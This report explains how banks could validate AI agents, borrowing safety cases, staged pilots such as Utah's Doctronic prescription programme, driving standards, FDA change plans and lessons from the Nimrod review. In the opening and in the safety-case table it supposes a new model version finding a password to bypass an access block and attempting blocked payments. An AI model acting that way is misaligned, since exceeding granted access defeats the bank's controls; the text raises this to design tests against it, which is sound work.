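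The bank may not have to repeat every test when the model changes. If it knows that the credential can't open the payment system, a new model doesn't alter that. But a more capable model may find another way in, such as a password in a shared folder, so the bank should test whether the new version can get round the block. It should also compare how often the two versions attempt to move money. If the old version tried once a month and the new one tries every day, the new agent is more dangerous, even though the software stops every attempt.

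### Whether constant retesting costs too much

Whether full retesting is practical depends on how much time the agent saves. Suppose a full retest of the alert agent takes 300 hours and the developer updates the model six times a year. Retesting would take 1,800 hours a year, about 5% of the 36,000 hours the agent saves. For an agent that saves only 100 hours a month, or 1,200 a year, the same testing would take more time than the agent saves. The bank could automate most of the tests for a small agent, skip some updates, or restrict the agent to tasks where mistakes hardly matter.

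Delaying an update can also cause harm, since the new version may be safer. Suppose an update will either halve the agent's 100 monthly mistakes or triple them, and either testing or ordinary use would show which within a month. Waiting a month would allow 50 avoidable mistakes if the update is good, while adopting it at once would add 200 mistakes if it is bad. Waiting therefore leads to fewer mistakes on average if the chance of a bad update is more than 20%. If the old version has a serious known defect, such as a way to close alerts without approval, the bank should instead switch the agent off or move to the new version under tighter limits.

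The bank can often avoid the choice by introducing the new version gradually. It could give the new version 500 of the month's 10,000 alerts and have investigators review them independently before anyone acts on them. The review would take 167 hours, and a bad update would do little harm in the meantime. If the bank rejected any version that made ten or more mistakes, it would catch one with a 3% error rate about 93% of the time and wrongly reject one as good as the old version about 3% of the time.

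All of this depends on the old version remaining available. If a retest takes a month and the developer withdraws the old version after two weeks' notice, the bank must spend the remaining two weeks with an untested agent or no agent. It should therefore negotiate the notice period before signing the contract.

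## How other regulated sectors argue that a system is safe enough

A bank can test its AI agent, log every approval and put an expiry date on every result without explaining why these steps justify relying on the agent. Firms in nuclear power, rail and defence have to write that explanation down in a safety case, which is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting.

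Britain has used safety cases more than most countries. A nuclear operator there must produce them to keep its licence, and the Ministry of Defence asks for them on military equipment. European suppliers of railway signalling write them too. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain began requiring them offshore as well. The operator has to show that its installation is safe, and the regulator looks for flaws in the argument. This suits new technology, because the operator usually understands it better than the regulator.

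### Claim, argument, evidence and doubt

Railway signalling is a simple example. The claim is that a signal never shows green when there is a train on the track ahead. The evidence includes tests of an electrical circuit that runs through the rails. The argument is that these tests support the claim because a current in the rails holds the signal at green until a train's wheels divert the current, which turns the signal red. A broken wire or a power cut also stops the current, so the most likely faults turn the signal red.

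A good safety case also includes the counter-evidence that could defeat it. *Eliminative Argumentation* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2015) distinguishes doubts about the claim, the evidence and the argument. For example, the claim might be that the signal behind a stationary train is always red. A report of a green signal there would show that the claim is false. A faulty meter would make the test results unreliable. Crushed leaves on the rails would defeat the argument, because they can insulate the wheels so that current keeps flowing through the track circuit and the signal stays green. This happens on real railways, and no number of tests on clean track would reveal it.

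The writers also have to state how safe the system must be. British operators must reduce a risk until any further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. Under this test, a bank would probably have to spend $4,000 a month on extra review to prevent $3,000 of harm, because $4,000 is not grossly more than $3,000. An ordinary comparison of costs and benefits would rule out that spending. French railways have used a different test, under which a new system must be at least as safe overall as the one it replaces.

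### A safety case for the alert agent

In this sketch for the invented alert agent, the main claim is that the agent and the analysts who review its work escalate, between them, at least 95% of the alerts that deserve investigation. Four smaller claims support it.

| Claim | Evidence | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent cannot act on an alert by itself | Testers tried to make it close alerts and file reports, and the software blocked every attempt | A new model version finds a password that gives it more access |
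| The agent and the analysts together miss fewer than 5% of the alerts that deserve an investigation | They missed six of 300 old alerts that had led to reports to the authorities | The analysts took more care because they knew it was a test |
| The agent passes alerts outside its scope to a person | It passed on all 300 in the test | Real ones are harder to recognise |
| The bank will notice if performance changes | It reruns 60 old alerts every night, and investigators redo 500 closed ones every month | Launderers adopt a method that appears in neither set |

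The bank argues that an analyst has a chance to catch every mistaken recommendation, and that it has measured how often analysts miss one. Six misses in 300 is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.7% to 4.3%, which supports the claim that analysts miss fewer than 5%. The measurement applies only to the kinds of alert in the test, so the agent has to recognise when an alert is of another kind. It also goes out of date, so the bank has to keep checking that it still holds.

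The bank can remove some of the doubts by hiding the old alerts in the analysts' normal work, as it does with planted errors, and by searching the agent's environment for passwords.

Whatever the bank does, it can't rule out that it is missing suspicious activity its investigators don't recognise. The 300 old alerts used in the test all concern customers whom the investigators recognised as suspicious. Suppose the agent sees 200 alerts a month that deserve an investigation, and 50 of them involve a method that the investigators have always mistaken for honest business. If the agent and the analysts escalate 147 (98%) of the other 150 and none of the 50, they have escalated only about 74% of the 200, but the test still gives 98%. Redoing closed alerts won't reveal the problem either, because the investigators who redo them make the same mistake.

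Police requests can help a little. If detectives ask for the records of a customer whose alerts the bank closed, the bank learns of a possible miss from someone who didn't rely on its investigators. But the police ask only about people they already suspect. The honest course is to limit the claim to the alerts the bank's own investigators would recognise, and to have a named manager accept the remaining risk.

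### Why testing cannot prove extreme reliability

Aircraft designers aim for less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours from any single cause. Two 1993 papers showed that nobody could demonstrate such a rate for software just by running it.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli of NASA, argues that testing cannot practically show that software fails less than once in a billion hours. By the 3/n rule, n hours without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 3/n per hour. A tester would therefore need three billion hours without a failure, which would take 342 years with 1,000 copies running day and night.

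Engineers had hoped to avoid this by having separate teams write several versions of a program and letting the versions vote. If each of two versions fails once in 30,000 runs and they fail independently, they fail together only once in 900 million runs. But Butler and Finelli pointed out that testing for independence at that level takes as long as testing the combined system. Knight and Leveson (1986) also ran a million tests on 27 programs written separately to the same specification, and found that they failed together far more often than independent programs would. A bank that has one AI agent check another likewise can't assume that the two fail independently.

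Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked how much confidence a clean record should give. Suppose an observer starts with no useful knowledge of the failure rate and then sees the system run for a time t₀ without failing. If conditions stay the same, then:

chance of no failure in the next t = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the chance is one half, so a system that has run perfectly for ten years has only an even chance of running perfectly for another ten. Its chance of running perfectly for another 990 years is 1%. After 300 correct recommendations in a row, the alert agent would have about a 3% chance of getting the next 10,000 all correct.

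Someone with good reasons to trust the design can start with more confidence, but most of their final confidence then comes from those reasons rather than from the operating record. The safety argument therefore also needs evidence about the design. For aircraft software, engineers trace every requirement to the code that meets it and check that their tests run that code.

Nobody can do this for a large language model, because no line of its code corresponds to "recognise a false invoice". But a bank can get good design evidence about the ordinary software around the agent. For example, a program that blocks payments above $50,000 may be short enough for an engineer to read in full, or even prove correct.

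Most bank uses don't need extreme reliability. The tolerable rates below are invented, and the third column applies the 3/n rule.

| Failure | Tolerable rate | Clean record needed | Can the bank show it by operation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The alert agent makes a wrong recommendation | 1 in 100 | 300 alerts | Yes |
| An agent drafts a payment correction wrongly, and a person reviews it | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 drafts | Yes, in 15 days at 200 a day |
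| An agent pays the wrong supplier without anyone's approval | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 payments | Yes, in 300 days at 1,000 a day |
| A trading agent bankrupts the firm | Once in 1,000 years | 3,000 years | No |
| An agent that controls access rights halts all the bank's payments | Once in 1,000 years | 3,000 years | No |

The last two closely resemble the problem that Butler and Finelli described, because a single failure could do enormous damage. In August 2012, faulty software at the American trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of orders to the market while trying to fill 212 customer orders. The firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes and needed new investors within days to survive.

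A bank can often justify such a use by adding a separate safeguard, so that the agent itself doesn't have to be as reliable. Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, has a computer system that shuts down the reactor in an emergency, and a second shutdown system that uses no software. Similarly, a separate program could stop a trading agent once its orders reach a fixed total. If the agent trades out of control once in ten years and the program fails to stop it one time in 100, a disaster happens once in 1,000 years. The bank can check the program's failure rate by testing it 300 times in an afternoon. It still has to show that whatever makes the agent malfunction, such as bad price data, doesn't also disable the program.

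### Utah's staged pilot

Doctronic, an AI service in Utah, is a current medical example of a system that is supposed to earn its autonomy. Since January 2026, people in the state have been able to use it to renew prescriptions for $4. Utah temporarily waived some of its rules for the company. The system covers about 190 medicines and may not handle controlled drugs, start a treatment or change one. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out three phases.

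| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | All later ones | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Press accounts describe a stricter condition for leaving Phase One. Deseret News (2026) reported in April that the system had to complete 250 renewals in each of nine drug classes, and Fortune (2026) also described 250 per category. With 250 renewals in a class and no mistakes, the error rate for that class could still be as high as 1.2%. If the 250 were instead spread evenly over all nine classes, each would have about 28, and the upper limit on its error rate would be about 10%.

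The pilot has moved more slowly than the company hoped. In July, Perrone's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that Doctronic expected to switch to full automation soon. About a month later, Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* still described it as in Phase One. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), patients made 2,317 requests from January to September and the AI completed fewer than 600. At most two classes could therefore have reached 250 by the end of September, so under the stricter condition the pilot was still in Phase One. The 12-month agreement, which the state's medical licensing board dates to 6 January 2026, would need renewing in January 2027.

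Doctronic's best-known result is 97% agreement with doctors. Fierce Healthcare reports that one doctor agreed with 91% of the AI's recommendations to renew, and a second doctor reviewed the rest. The company counted a renewal as appropriate if either doctor accepted it. Because the second doctor reviewed only the disagreements, their review could raise the score but not lower it. They might have objected to some of the recommendations that the first doctor accepted.

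The doctors also judged each case on the information the AI had gathered. Some of the medicines, such as levothyroxine for the thyroid, need regular blood tests. Nonalgorithmic cites researchers who found no evidence in the public documents that the system can access laboratory results. If it can't, and a patient wrongly says that their tests were fine, the AI and the doctor may agree on a dangerous renewal. The alert agent's safety case leaves the same doubt, because the investigators can miss the same things as the agent.

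In 13 of the reviewed renewals, both doctors disagreed with the AI and someone flagged a safety concern. If the doctors reviewed fewer than 600 renewals, that is more than 2%. The company reports no harm to patients, but because doctors check every renewal, this is weak evidence about what would happen without them.

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards, and asked for a suspension. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), because a doctor was still approving every renewal. That is a fair answer for Phase One, but it won't apply in the later phases, which worried the board more.

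Utah has since made some improvements. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* criticised the lack of any plan for an independent evaluation. In the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the licensing board, officials report that an independent evaluation has begun and that one drug is no longer on the list.

A bank could copy the phases for its alert agent, but it should add pass marks. Doctronic's proposal lists what to measure in each phase, such as the rate of agreement with doctors, but doesn't give the rate that would count as success. Whoever decides whether the system advances can therefore choose the standard after seeing the results. The bank might instead commit in advance to letting the agent close the simplest alerts only after it has handled 3,000 of them without missing a launderer, and to bringing back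 full review after the first miss.

A draft Utah law may also give banks a useful definition of "meaningful review". Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes the draft, which was published on 24 November and covers medical AI. A clinician has to evaluate the particular output for the particular patient before it reaches the patient, and be able to change or reject it. And it doesn't count if the clinician only checks a sample, checks afterwards, or has too many outputs, too little time or too little information. Under that definition, Doctronic would have meaningful review only in Phase One. An analyst with two minutes to review each alert would probably not meet the definition either.

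### A legal standard of driving

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 instead uses human drivers as the benchmark. Before a car may drive itself on the road, the government must find that it can do so safely and legally, judging safety by a published statement of principles. Ministers must write these principles with the aim that self-driving vehicles reach a level of safety "equivalent to, or higher than, that of careful and competent human drivers", and that roads become safer overall than they would otherwise be. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, liken part of the scheme to a driving test for the vehicle.

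The wording sets a higher standard than that of the average driver, who is sometimes tired, drunk or looking at a phone. The choice of human comparison also matters in a bank. Suppose analysts under their normal workload miss 3% of the alerts that deserve an investigation, and careful, competent analysts with enough time miss 1%. An agent that misses 2% is better than the bank's actual staff but worse than the careful, competent analysts. A bank that claims its agent is "as good as a person" should say which of these two groups it is using for comparison.

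The Act also makes a company answer for how an authorised car behaves while driving itself, and the person in the driver's seat is generally not guilty of an offence because of how it drives. By contrast, a bank that makes an analyst sign for 250 recommendations a day largely places responsibility on the analyst.

The Act became law in May 2024, but the authorisation scheme depends on further regulations. The government asked for evidence on the safety principles in the summer of 2025 and set the second half of 2027 as its target for the full scheme. It also planned to allow pilots of self-driving taxis and buses from spring 2026 under separate permits.

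Testing has limits even when the law sets a safety standard. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher than that of American drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Assessors therefore also need other evidence, such as simulations and the car's behaviour in near-collisions.

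Driving is also one task that millions of people do in much the same way, so a single standard can cover it. Banks use agents for many different jobs, and careful work by a mortgage officer has little in common with careful work by a payments clerk.

### Approving changes before they happen

Software that learns or gets frequent updates is difficult to approve because it changes after approval. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, normally has to review a significant change before the manufacturer may sell the changed device. A 2022 law allows the FDA to approve a plan for future changes together with the device. The FDA calls this a predetermined change control plan, and finalised its guidance on such plans for AI devices in December 2024.

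In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, the method for making and testing each one, and the effect on benefits and risks. Suppose a device finds bleeding in brain scans. The plan might allow the manufacturer to retrain it on images from a new type of scanner, provided that it then finds at least 95% of the bleeds in 1,000 scans that weren't used to train it. If it finds fewer, the manufacturer can't release the change under the plan. The device also has to keep its intended use, so the manufacturer couldn't use the plan to make it look for tumours.

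The alert agent's validators could approve a similar plan before the developer's next update. They might allow a new model version if it makes fewer than ten mistakes on 500 fresh alerts and never attempts a blocked action. Agreeing on these conditions in advance avoids arguments about the pass mark when the old version is about to be withdrawn.

The bank's plan would still be weaker than the manufacturer's, because a manufacturer knows what it is changing and can look for the side effects it expects. A bank often learns only that there is a new version, so its plan can specify which tests to run but not what will change.

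### How a safety case becomes paperwork

On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod, a British military surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. The fire probably started when leaking or overflowing fuel reached a very hot pipe. The aircraft's safety case, finished the year before, should have identified this danger.

The British government asked the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave to find out why the safety case for the Nimrod, a military aircraft, had failed. *The Nimrod Review* (2009) concluded that those involved had treated the safety case as a paperwork exercise. Almost everyone assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because Nimrods had flown for more than 30 years. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, left more than 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, but gave its customer the impression that it had finished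 the job. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported the work without having read the reports.

The safety case was meant to find hazards that the aircraft's record hadn't revealed, but the length of that record made people less inclined to look. A bank could easily make the same mistake with an agent that has run for two years without a scandal. A consultant would write 200 pages and put the open questions in an appendix, and the committee would approve the document without assessing its contents.

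Haddon-Cave wanted safety cases to be renamed "risk cases" and to be short, easy to understand and written in-house by people who knew the aircraft. For the alert agent, this would mean having the investigators help write the case and putting the unresolved doubts on the first page. An auditor could ask the manager who signed the case to explain the largest doubt from memory.

Leveson (2011) raises a deeper objection in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, which is that people told to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and will tend to find some. Leveson would rather have them look for ways it could be dangerous. The objection is a good one, but a bank can partly address it through effective challenge, by giving a separate team the job of refuting the safety case.

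### What carries over to banks

Banks can adopt the structure of a safety case almost unchanged. They can also copy the staged release, the comparison with a competent person and the change plan agreed in advance. The assumptions behind the numbers apply less well to banking.

When a reactor leaks or a train passes a red signal, instruments usually record it and people notice, so a clean record is some evidence that the system is safe. A bank often can't see its agent's mistakes, so its argument that the agent is safe enough has to depend more on deliberately searching for them.

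Banks also face attackers who adapt to their checks. Suppose the payment agent accepts one forged invoice in 100, and the clerk who reviews its work accepts one in ten of those. If the forgeries were like random faults, one in 1,000 would get through. But a gang that gets one invoice past both can send 50 more like it, and most of them may get through too. Nuclear plants and airlines also defend against attackers, but they face hazards such as metal fatigue that don't adapt to inspections. A bank should therefore treat a failure rate measured on past fraud as an estimate that may become outdated as criminals look for new ways past its checks.

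Unlike the melting point of steel, the behavior of bank customers changes in a recession. More customers may move savings suddenly or take cash jobs, and an agent tested in good years may misread both. The bank can include numerical assumptions about customer behavior in the case. For example, if it tested the alert agent when 10% of alerts involved cash businesses, the case could lapse when that share passes 15%.

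Banks can learn from mistakes more easily than nuclear operators, who can't allow even a small meltdown. A bank can let an agent handle 500 low-value cases, correct the five it gets wrong and compensate the customers. This works only for mistakes that the bank can find and undo, such as a wrong $30 fee, and not for a false report to the police, which it can't withdraw.
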